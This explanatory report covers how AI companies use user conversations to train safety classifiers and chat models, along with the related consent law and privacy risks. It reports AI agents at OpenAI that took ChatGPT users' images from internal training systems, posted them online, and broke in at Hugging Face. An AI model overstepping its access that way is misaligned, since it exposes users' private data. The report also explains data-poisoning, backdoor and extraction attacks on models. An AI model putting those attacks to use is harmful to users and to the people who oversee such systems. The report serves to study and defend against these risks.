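# User conversations as safety training data, and how attackers can influence it

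## How user conversations become safety training data

In safety training, a company teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, or teaches a separate model, called a safety classifier, to label inputs and outputs as allowed or harmful. Staff and contractors write some of the training examples, and AI models generate more. Others come from production traffic, meaning the conversations real users have with a deployed system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Production traffic contains jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give an answer its safety training should prevent) that people actually try, along with far more ordinary requests that a safeguard should allow.

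It also contains whatever anyone with an account chooses to type, so an attacker can write text that ends up in a training set and is meant to make the trained system worse. How well this works depends on what the company does with the conversation afterward.

### From the chat window to a released model

Suppose a user who wants to avoid dangerous mixtures asks an assistant which household cleaning products are unsafe to combine. The assistant refuses because the question resembles a request for a recipe, and the user presses thumbs down.

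The company logs the exchange, and the log usually contains more than the one question. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the chat data it may use to improve its models includes the entire related conversation, but not raw files from a connected service such as Google Drive unless the user copies them in. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a single thumbs up or thumbs down lets the company train on the whole conversation.

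The company's terms and the user's settings, including any opt-out from training, determine whether it may use the log. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways a consumer chat can enter training: the user has allowed it, sent feedback, or opted in some other way (such as by joining a testing programme), or Anthropic has flagged the conversation for safety review. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy.

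Flags come from automatic scoring, which can happen during the chat. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one such classifier, which the company offers free to outside developers. It takes text and images and returns a yes-or-no flag and scores for thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send a request to a reviewer or act against an account. A company can also use the scores to sort its own logs. The cleaning question might score well above small talk and well below an open threat.

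People can label only a small part of the traffic, and a random sample would consist mostly of conversations that teach a classifier nothing new. Active learning can address this by using the current model to choose the examples most worth labelling, often the ones on which it is least certain. The cleaning question would probably be chosen because its score is middling. OpenAI published a sampling method based on this approach in 2022.

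Someone then has to decide what the right response would have been. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers and disconnects the chats from users' accounts before they go to outside contractors. The reviewers judge whether the response was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest a better one. An AI model can do the same job from written rules at lower cost, but it makes its own errors. For the cleaning question, a good reviewer would mark the request harmless and write an answer that names the combinations to avoid. The label becomes a training example for the classifier, and the answer becomes one for the chat model.

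After training, the company tests the new version, partly on production traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from production and from human red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. OpenAI also retries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the vulnerabilities they exploited are still fixed. After the model is released, its users generate new logs.

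The time between collecting training data and releasing a model can be short. Some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra dates from as late as 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the model went on the EU market on 3 September. OpenAI does not say whether the latest data included chats. Companies also keep some chats for years, so a single hostile conversation could enter several rounds of training. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

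### Three models, three kinds of signal

A company may train three different models on this material, and each takes something different from the user.

The chat model, which answers users, learns from prompts paired with good answers, and users mainly supply the prompts. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how highly people would rate it. It learns from ratings, which can be thumbs up and down or choices between two answers. The safety classifier learns from labeled prompts and answers. Users supply the text, and their reports, together with automatic flags, influence which texts get a label and sometimes what the label is.

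The reward model is used in preference tuning, which trains a chat model to give more of the answers that people rated highly and fewer of those they rated poorly. If people keep preferring an answer that warns about mixing bleach and ammonia to a flat refusal, the tuned model will warn more and refuse less. In the standard version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices, and the company then trains the chat model to favour high-scoring answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons. Either way, the model generalises from the ratings to prompts that nobody rated, which is largely why a dishonest rating is useful to an attacker.

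Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither company says how much of this data comes from ordinary users and how much from paid raters.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations, such as the cleaning question, that it wrongly flags. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful conversations that it misses, such as a fraudster's request that passes as office correspondence. Since harmful conversations are rare, even a low false positive rate can fill a review queue with harmless text. For example, if 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%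 catches 900 of the harmful conversations but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve flags are false.

Companies sometimes accept many false positives to reduce the number of harmful requests they miss. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, because a missed request might help somebody develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later rewrote the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, developed new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic does not say whether any of the new training data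 came from user logs.

### Why companies want real traffic

If good rules and freshly made examples can do that much, the case for using people's conversations needs some support. The most specific support comes from OpenAI's description of the data behind its moderation model. OpenAI builds the dataset in a repeating loop that combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, active learning, labels from expert annotators, and synthetic examples made for a particular purpose. It says it does this because the classifier has to perform well in its own products.

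Real conversations contain slang, typing errors, mixed languages and unclear purposes, which people tend to leave out when they invent test cases. Public datasets have some of this too, but their labels follow other people's definitions. For example, OpenAI classifies hateful content aimed at chess players as harassment, because its "hate" category covers only protected groups. Training on a dataset that labels such messages as hate would give the classifier the wrong definition, so OpenAI needs annotators who know its categories.

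According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company uses synthetic examples where real data is sparse or imbalanced. They can also correct a bias in real data. Moderation models tend to treat the mere mention of some groups as a sign of hate, so OpenAI took templates of insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. For an earlier version of the model, 69,000 such examples raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, over all possible thresholds, what share of the classifier's flags are right and what share of the harmful content it catches. A perfect classifier scores 1.

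There is thus a before-and-after comparison for synthetic data, but OpenAI gives none for production data in the current model. It trained and tested the model on both production and public data but published results only on public data, where scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer cannot tell from these scores how well the classifier performs on live traffic, or how much worse it would be without training on production data.

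Anthropic made a similar case when it asked users in 2025 to allow training on their chats. It told them that this would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic was seeking their permission and offered no measurements, but the claim is plausible. How often a classifier misses harmful content or flags harmless content depends on the conversations it receives, and only production traffic shows what those are. Production traffic is also where new jailbreaks first appear in use. Some companies and researchers now retrain classifiers on generated variants of a new jailbreak soon after seeing it, a practice known as rapid response.

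### Poisoning and back doors

Poisoning means adding examples to training data to change what the trained model does. For example, a group could poison a classifier by reporting thousands of ordinary chemistry questions as dangerous, so that the retrained classifier starts to flag chemistry homework.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied or shaped, which can be very different from the attacker's share of the traffic. If 100 of ten million logged conversations are hostile, the attacker's share of the traffic is 0.001%. If the company then selects 10,000 of those conversations for labelling and its selection method picks all 100 hostile ones, the poisoning rate is 1%, a thousand times higher. A method that selects unusual or uncertain examples could well do this, since hostile examples are often both.

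A back door is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen cue is present. For example, a classifier might catch threats reliably except in messages that contain one particular phrase. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the technique in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on images. The experimenters digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures, and the trained model then made specific mistakes about signs with stickers. Ordinary testing easily misses a back door because the model behaves normally whenever the cue is absent. An attacker can also poison a model without a cue, by targeting every message that mentions a given name or discusses a given subject.

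Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker supplies examples and the victim trains on them in its own way, from model poisoning, where the attacker also tampers with the training procedure. A person with a chat account can only poison data. Many published data poisoning experiments assume the attacker knows the training procedure, but a chat user does not, so the reported success rates may not apply to a commercial pipeline.

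In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human labeller would call correct, and the damage comes from the choice of examples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels too. Clean-label attacks are generally harder to detect. The review's other measures include efficiency (how much an attack achieves for the amount of data poisoned) and persistence (whether the effect survives later training on clean data). Persistence is especially relevant to a company that retrains on fresh logs every few weeks.

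### What an outsider can control, and why they might want to

Attackers have different aims. Some want the system to miss harm, which for a classifier means a higher false negative rate, either across a whole category or only when the input triggers a back door. Others may want the system to refuse harmless requests. A competitor could gain if a rival's assistant turned customers away, and a political group could gain if an assistant refused to discuss its opponents. An attacker who wants to plant false content would target the chat model, for example to make it recommend a product or repeat an invented claim about a person. A classifier that returns only labels and scores can't produce such content. An attacker can also waste reviewers' time without changing any model, by sending masses of borderline text that the classifier flags and a person then has to read.

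The table shows these aims alongside the powers an outsider might have. The first three rows cover what goes into a single training example, and the last two cover how many examples the outsider can supply.

| What the outsider controls | How that comes about | What the company still decides | Aims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | The outsider types messages; the company selects and labels them | Selection, label, wording of the corrected answer | Wasting reviewers' time; making the system miss harm or over-refuse, but only through correctly labelled examples |
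| The prompt and the rating | The outsider also presses thumbs up or down on the answers | Whether the rating counts, and how heavily | Planting false content; pushing the chat model towards refusing or towards complying |
| The prompt and the label | The company turns user reports into labels without a check, or uses an automatic labeller that the text can mislead | Whether anybody checks the label | Making a classifier miss harm or flag harmless text; back doors |
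| One account | Ordinary sign-up | Limits on each account; bans | Narrow changes on rare topics, where few other examples compete |
| Many coordinated accounts | One person or a group runs several accounts towards one aim | Whether it spots the link between the accounts | All of the above on a larger scale, with the look of independent agreement |

Which row applies depends on the company's design. An outsider controls the prompt in every case, but controls the label only if the company allows it, either by treating a report as the final label or by letting a model label text that an attacker wrote to influence that model. The rows are also less distinct than the table suggests, because someone who controls only the prompt can still affect selection by writing the borderline messages that active learning favours.

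### How much traffic enters safety training

The little that the public knows about how much user data goes into training comes mostly from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment, the stage that includes the chat model's safety training. But the Commission asks for only what it calls "minimal information" about user data: answers to two yes-or-no questions, a general description of the products involved and the type of media. Providers need not give the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a matter of trade secrets.

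The first question is whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model, and the second is whether it trained on user data from its other products. Anthropic answers yes to both for Claude Opus 5. It names chats from users who sent feedback or gave permission, and adds that it may use data from its employees' work with internal models. Meta also answers yes to both in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark, and names Facebook and Instagram. SpacexAI, formerly called xAI, answers yes to both in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Google names user chats with Gemini Apps as training data. OpenAI answers no to the first question for GPT-6 Astra and yes to the second, and names ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The "no" probably means only that Astra had no public users before its release, although people were already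 using ChatGPT with earlier models.

None of the five companies discloses how many user conversations it trains on or what share of the training data they make up, and none reports safety training separately. They also do not disclose how many flagged conversations get a label, how often a user's report decides that label, or how much one account can contribute. Companies probably disclose even less about safety classifiers, because the disclosure duty applies to general-purpose models and seems not to cover narrow classifiers.

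In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, reports that it evaluated 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. The typical grades were C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The group blames the providers, accusing most of them of box-ticking. That seems fair for crawled websites, since the Commission asks for domain names and the group found no provider that listed them. For user data, the gap is in the template itself, because a company could answer every question in full and still reveal no amounts. An outside researcher can measure how many hostile examples it takes to change a test model, but without those amounts cannot work out what share of a real safety training set the examples would make up.

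## Deciding whose conversations may be used

The companies' terms make clear whether most conversations may be used for training. They are less clear when a safety classifier has flagged a conversation but the user has opted out of training.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns training off. Anthropic's default is less clear. Anthropic asks new users to choose at sign-up, and it required existing users to choose by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude, so its help pages describe training as something the user allows. But its privacy policy permits training unless the user opts out, and *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) treats the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies'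 terms.

An opt-out doesn't always cover past conversations. OpenAI's applies only to new ones. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, opting out also keeps earlier chats out of future training, but it doesn't affect training runs already in progress or models already trained. Microsoft said in a December 2025 FAQ that its opt-out covered past conversations and could take up to 30 days to apply, but in newer guidance it mentions only future conversations.

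Microsoft also excludes some people from training, including anyone under 18 or not signed in, and users in Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Exclusions and opt-outs like these skew the remaining data. On ratings, Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) mentions only that the company's models can learn from thumbs up and down in aggregate.

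| Company and date of terms | How a consumer opts out | How long the company keeps consumer chats | Business and API accounts | What a rating does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June to December 2026 | Training setting or privacy portal; temporary chats | OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified data; it may keep temporary chats for 30 days | No training unless the organisation opts in | Lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
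| Anthropic, privacy policy of 10 September 2026 and undated help pages | Training setting; incognito chats | Anthropic keeps chats up to 5 years if the user allows training, and up to 2 years if its systems flag them; it removes other deleted chats within 30 days | Anthropic does not train on them unless the customer allows it or somebody sends feedback | Lets Anthropic keep the whole conversation for up to 5 years and train on it |
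| Google, 13 and 26 October 2026 | "Keep activity" setting; temporary chats | Google keeps chats 18 months by default, 72 hours if the setting is off, and up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Google lets the organisation's administrator control the activity setting | Lets Google use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Microsoft, December 2025 and an undated newer page | Separate settings for text and voice | Microsoft keeps chats 18 months by default | Microsoft does not train on Copilot chats from organisational accounts | Adds to aggregate data that models can learn from (August 2024) |

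A user can easily undo an opt-out by accident with the rating button. Google's version covers the most data, since the 24 hours of chats can include uploaded files and data from connected apps. In a business, one employee's thumbs down can allow training on a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise exclude. Anthropic lets the owners of Team and Enterprise accounts turn the button off. In the Playground, a page for trying out models on OpenAI's developer platform, a user who gives a thumbs down can choose to share the conversation and its files with OpenAI.

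The wording of these terms also changes often. An OpenAI policy page dated 13 March 2026 does not mention the effect of a rating, but OpenAI's help article did by June. A company that trains on old logs therefore needs to know both the terms that applied on the day of each conversation and the user's current setting.

### The Stanford study of six developers

Meta and SpacexAI also train on users' interactions, but the EU's template for training summaries doesn't cover opt-outs, retention or ratings. A study by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), provides some outside evidence about Meta.

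The researchers compared Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each company, they collected the privacy policy, the policies it linked to, and the guidance users could reach from the chat window, 28 documents in all. They based their method on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow, and checked whether each company trains on what users type, what kinds of personal data it collects for training, and how users can opt in or out.

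All six companies trained on consumer chats by default. Some offered no opt-out, and some kept chats indefinitely. Only some said they remove identifying information before training. Companies with several products, including Meta, routinely combined chats with data such as search queries, purchases and social media activity. Most took no steps to keep children's conversations out of training. The researchers recommended a federal privacy law, training only on the chats of people who opt in, and filtering personal information out of chats by default.

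The study covers what companies told their users in 2025, and some of those terms have since changed. The researchers read documents and did not inspect any pipeline, so the study can't show what the companies do with the data. King made the same point a year later in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), saying that once data goes into training, outsiders don't know what the companies remove or how they try to clean it. The sample also leaves out SpacexAI. Still, a reader with no legal training would have had to read several long documents per company to learn what the researchers learned, which weakens any argument that users knowingly agreed.

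### The safety-flag exception

Of the four companies in the table, Anthropic has the most explicit exception for conversations flagged for safety. According to its help page, it may use conversations "flagged for safety review" to improve detection and enforcement, including by "training models for use by our Safeguards team", regardless of the user's training setting. The page still had this wording in August 2026.

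Anthropic's legal documents are broader than its help page. In both the January and July 2026 versions of its privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic writes that it "will" use flagged inputs and outputs for "model improvement", in order to "detect harmful content, enforce our policies, or advance AI safety research". Its terms of service, also archived by ConductAtlas, use the phrase "model training". The help page suggests a classifier that a safety team runs internally, but safety research could also include teaching Claude itself to refuse, and the wording of the legal documents doesn't rule that out.

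Automated systems can flag a conversation without a person's involvement. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* applies the exception to conversations that "our safety classifiers flag", and the company's retention page refers to automated systems. When those systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

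The exception is also older than Anthropic's general use of chats for training. Under earlier terms, Anthropic promised not to train on material that wasn't publicly available, except for feedback and material flagged for trust and safety review. Anthropic kept the exception when it changed the surrounding terms in 2025. This history makes the exception less surprising to a lawyer, but hardly to a user, since the July 2026 summary in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that users can control whether their conversations improve its models and doesn't mention the exception.

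A user has few ways to keep a flagged chat out of training. The training setting has no effect on flagged chats. Deleting a chat normally keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic reserves the right to retain chats as necessary to combat violations, and it does not say whether deletion stops training on a flagged one. The user can also object to the processing or ask for deletion. Where European or British data protection law applies, Anthropic promises an answer within a month, or up to three months for complex cases. It warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. Its help pages on training and retention describe no way to appeal the flag.

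It is unclear whether incognito chats can train Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that these chats are "not used for training" and are kept for 30 days by default. Anthropic's page about sensitive data says only that incognito chats do not improve Claude. It adds that flagged conversations may still improve Anthropic's "internal trust and safety models", and it does not exempt incognito chats. The two pages are consistent only if "training" on the first means training Claude. A cautious user should therefore assume that a flagged incognito chat can train a safety classifier, and Anthropic would be wise to clarify the wording before relying on that reading.

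The other companies are vaguer. Google promises not to train its AI models on temporary chats, or on chats from people who have turned "Keep activity" off and sent no feedback. It still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Its section on European law gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of this work. A classifier is an AI model, so the example may conflict with the promise. Microsoft's opt-out does not cover uses for "digital safety, security, and compliance purposes", which may or may not include training a classifier. OpenAI states no such exception in its account of training. It may keep temporary chats for safety and let staff read chats to investigate abuse, but it promises not to train its models on opted-out conversations unless the user sends feedback.

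The argument for an exception is that, if an opt-out were absolute, anyone planning to misuse a model would opt out first, and the company would lose the conversations that reveal new jailbreaks. Ordinary users would suffer, both as possible victims and because a classifier that learns from few real attacks may have to block more harmless requests to catch the rest.

But the exception doesn't cover every attacker, because it is part of Anthropic's consumer terms, and the company does not train on business or API traffic by default. An attacker with a stolen business login can therefore stay out of the training data, which a curious teenager on a free account can't do. Anthropic still monitors business and API traffic. According to its *Covered Models*, it keeps inputs and outputs for its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse only shows up across many requests.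 Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that some of the misuse behind this policy involved credentials stolen from business customers. After customers complained about retention, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

The argument against the exception is that a classifier's mistake takes away an innocent person's choice. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose every attacker has opted out, along with 30% of everyone else. The exception then releases the 900 harmful conversations and 2,997 harmless ones, so about three in four of the released conversations come from people who did nothing wrong. These people are also unlikely to be a random sample, because they include those who asked about overdoses, abuse or self-harm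 and may have opted out for that reason.

A company would want to train on wrongly flagged conversations too, since they can teach the classifier not to repeat the error, but the user still loses the choice. The case for an exception is strong when a person has confirmed that a conversation is harmful and weak when only a classifier has flagged it, but Anthropic's wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

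### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. The main candidates for training on chats are consent and legitimate interests. A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights and interests do not outweigh it. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models and to update safety classifiers. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic cites several bases, including legitimate interests and legal obligation, for preventing fraud, investigating abuse and enforcing its usage policy.

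The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It listed detecting fraudulent content and improving threat detection among the purposes that could qualify, and both are close to what a safety classifier does. Showing that the data is needed is harder, because a company doesn't need an opted-out user's conversation if invented examples or the chats of willing users would work as well. The Board also asks whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Someone who has switched training off would not, and in the Board's view a company can't establish that expectation merely by meeting its duty to inform users.

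Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Turning off a setting that allows training on one's conversations does not automatically count as such an objection, and a company may treat the two separately. Once a user does object, a general appeal to safety may not be enough. A company could plausibly show compelling grounds for keeping a new jailbreak in its training set, but would struggle to do so for a question about cleaning products.

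Sensitive data raises a bigger obstacle. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other matters unless a specific exemption applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not among the exemptions. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition can cover a whole set of data if the company collects it together and can't separate the sensitive items. Chat data is much like this, especially when the chats have been flagged. A person who describes suicidal thoughts has disclosed health data, and a correctly flagged chat may reveal a crime. The GDPR restricts data about crimes under a separate article. The Board left sensitive data out of its opinion.

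Chats also contain data about people other than the user. A user who pastes in a quarrel with a sister supplies the sister's personal data, but the sister has no account or setting to control its use and probably doesn't know it was shared. The GDPR requires companies to inform people when they get their data from someone else, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but they can't use it unless they know they were mentioned. Unlinking a chat from the user's account doesn't protect the sister if her name is in the text, so companies also try to mask names before training.

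Courts have given little guidance on private chats. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so it can no longer be relied on as a precedent. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on its users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In that urgent proceeding, the court accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interests, taking into account that users could object or make their posts private. That reasoning is hard to apply to a private conversation whose author has already opted out.

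The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and to allow sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object. That right would leave little room for a safety-flag exception based on legitimate interests, so a company that relies on one should watch for changes to the proposal's wording.

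### Private messages in a public chatbot

In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. People had uploaded these messages to other Scatter Lab apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection, and the company stretched the permission they gave there to cover the chatbot. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda after about three weeks, amid complaints about offensive remarks and personal details in its replies.

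In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The commission found that the company had trained on some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Its chatbot, Iruda, also chose replies from a database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so it could send a stranger a sentence that a real person had written to a partner.

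The privacy policies of Scatter Lab's apps mentioned the development of new services, but the regulator did not accept that people who logged in to have their relationships analysed could have expected their messages to be used in a chatbot. An exception for safety-flagged chats is more specific than that clause, and a classifier that returns a score cannot repeat a private message to a stranger. Both protections are lost if the company later uses the same flagged chats to train a model that writes text.

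### One flagged conversation from an opted-out user

Suppose the person who asked which cleaning products are unsafe to combine had opted out of training, and a classifier flagged the question anyway. A company with a safety-flag exception could decide what to do in this order:

1. Check the account and the date. If it is a business or API account whose owner has not agreed to training, or if the terms on that day contained no exception, leave the conversation out. Treat incognito and temporary chats the same way unless the terms clearly include them.
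2. Check whether the user rated an answer. A rating may give separate permission under the terms, and the company should record that as the reason for using the chat instead of the flag.
3. Have a trained person check the flag, with the account details hidden. If the flag was wrong, apply the opt-out again. The company can count the error and write a new example of the same kind of mistake without copying the user's words. The cleaning question goes no further than this.
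4. If the flag was right, ask whether the conversation adds anything. When willing users' chats or invented examples already cover the attack, use those.
5. Look for sensitive data and for other people. Remove what the example doesn't need. If the sensitive part is the reason the example is useful, leave the conversation out unless a lawyer has identified an exemption that covers it.
6. Check for an objection or a deletion request, and check again just before training starts, because removing an example from a dataset is far easier than removing its effect from a model.
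7. Limit the conversation to the safety classifier, and store the reason for using it, the version of the terms and a deletion date alongside it. Any team that wants it for another model has to start again at the first step.

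## Keeping personal information out of trained models

A conversation can leak even when a company has permission to train on it. Reviewers see its text, the company stores a copy in a dataset, and a model trained on the conversation may repeat parts of it to strangers.

Removing the account name from a conversation still leaves any names that appear in the text. In August 2025, contractors who rated chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they had seen users' names, phone numbers and photographs.

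Safety logs are more sensitive than other chat logs because classifiers select them for signs of self-harm, violence or crime. They therefore contain many accounts of overdoses, abusive partners, illnesses and offences. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A good self-harm classifier gathers many such conversations in one place.

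On a help page, Anthropic promises that when users allow it to train on their chats, it will separate those chats from the user's ID before using them. It doesn't repeat that promise on the page for chats flagged for safety review.

### How ChatGPT users' images ended up online

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI had identified 53 instances, and that the agents had sent the data out from its internal training and testing systems. The links were not publicly listed, and hosting providers had removed most but not all of the images by the time of the disclosure.

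The agents had access because OpenAI uses de-identified user data in part of its training, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Oreskovic (2026) also writes in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently got the images from the company's training data. The agents therefore got the images by accessing stored data inside OpenAI's training and testing systems. There is no sign that a model memorised and reproduced the images, or that a human reviewer copied them.

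Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information, to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. These steps make an image harder to trace but do not stop it from leaving the company. The released version of Privacy Filter also reads only text, so it would not hide a face in a photograph.

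OpenAI says it can't link the images back to accounts. That protects the users from anyone who finds the images, but it presumably also means that OpenAI can't tell those users what happened. The company would not say when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that the 53 cases could be 53 images or 53 users with several images each. The leak happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

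### How a model memorises text

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding specific training passages in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the model gives those passages a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage. The usual test takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

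The chance that a model reproduces a 50-token passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. If each probability is 0.5, the chance is about one in a thousand trillion. If each is 0.95, the chance is 7.7%, so a single failed attempt doesn't show that the passage is safe. Someone who tries 50 times has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once.

A successful extraction attempt can also mislead, because a model can output text it hasn't memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT to repeat a text. ChatGPT repeats a line from *Star Trek*, which was probably in its training data, but it also repeats newly written prose that can't have been. A sound test compares passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it. For user logs, a company can do this by randomly holding back some conversations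 from training.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reviews earlier work that found memorisation increases when the model is larger, when a passage appears more often in training, and when the attacker can supply more of the preceding text. Repetition is a particular concern for a company that keeps chats for years and reuses them in each training round.

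Chat models seldom recite training data in response to ordinary prompts, but this is weak protection. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some with personal details. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. A company that trains on user chats and then lets customers fine-tune the model should test whether fine-tuning can recover those chats.

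Conversations usually enter a model late in training, so experiments on that stage are the most relevant. Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the highest extraction rate in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They acted as a dishonest developer who plants a back door in an open model before someone else fine-tunes it on private data. They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, querying the fine-tuned versions from outside, and recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private prompts word for word, or up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. A company that trains its own base model doesn't face this attack, but one that builds a classifier or chat model on someone else's open model might.

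Preference tuning seems to carry less risk if the company uses a separate reward model. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu et al., 2024) found that a model was much less likely to memorise data used with a reward model than data used for direct fine-tuning. Training directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, increased the risk. Most passages that the model had memorised during earlier fine-tuning remained memorised after preference tuning.

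Exact matching may make such results look better than they are, because it misses close paraphrases, and a close paraphrase of someone's personal story can do as much harm as a copy. Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared outputs with training examples by meaning as well as by wording. They conservatively estimated that string matching misses about nine-tenths of the extractable data, and they also recovered examples from reinforcement learning.

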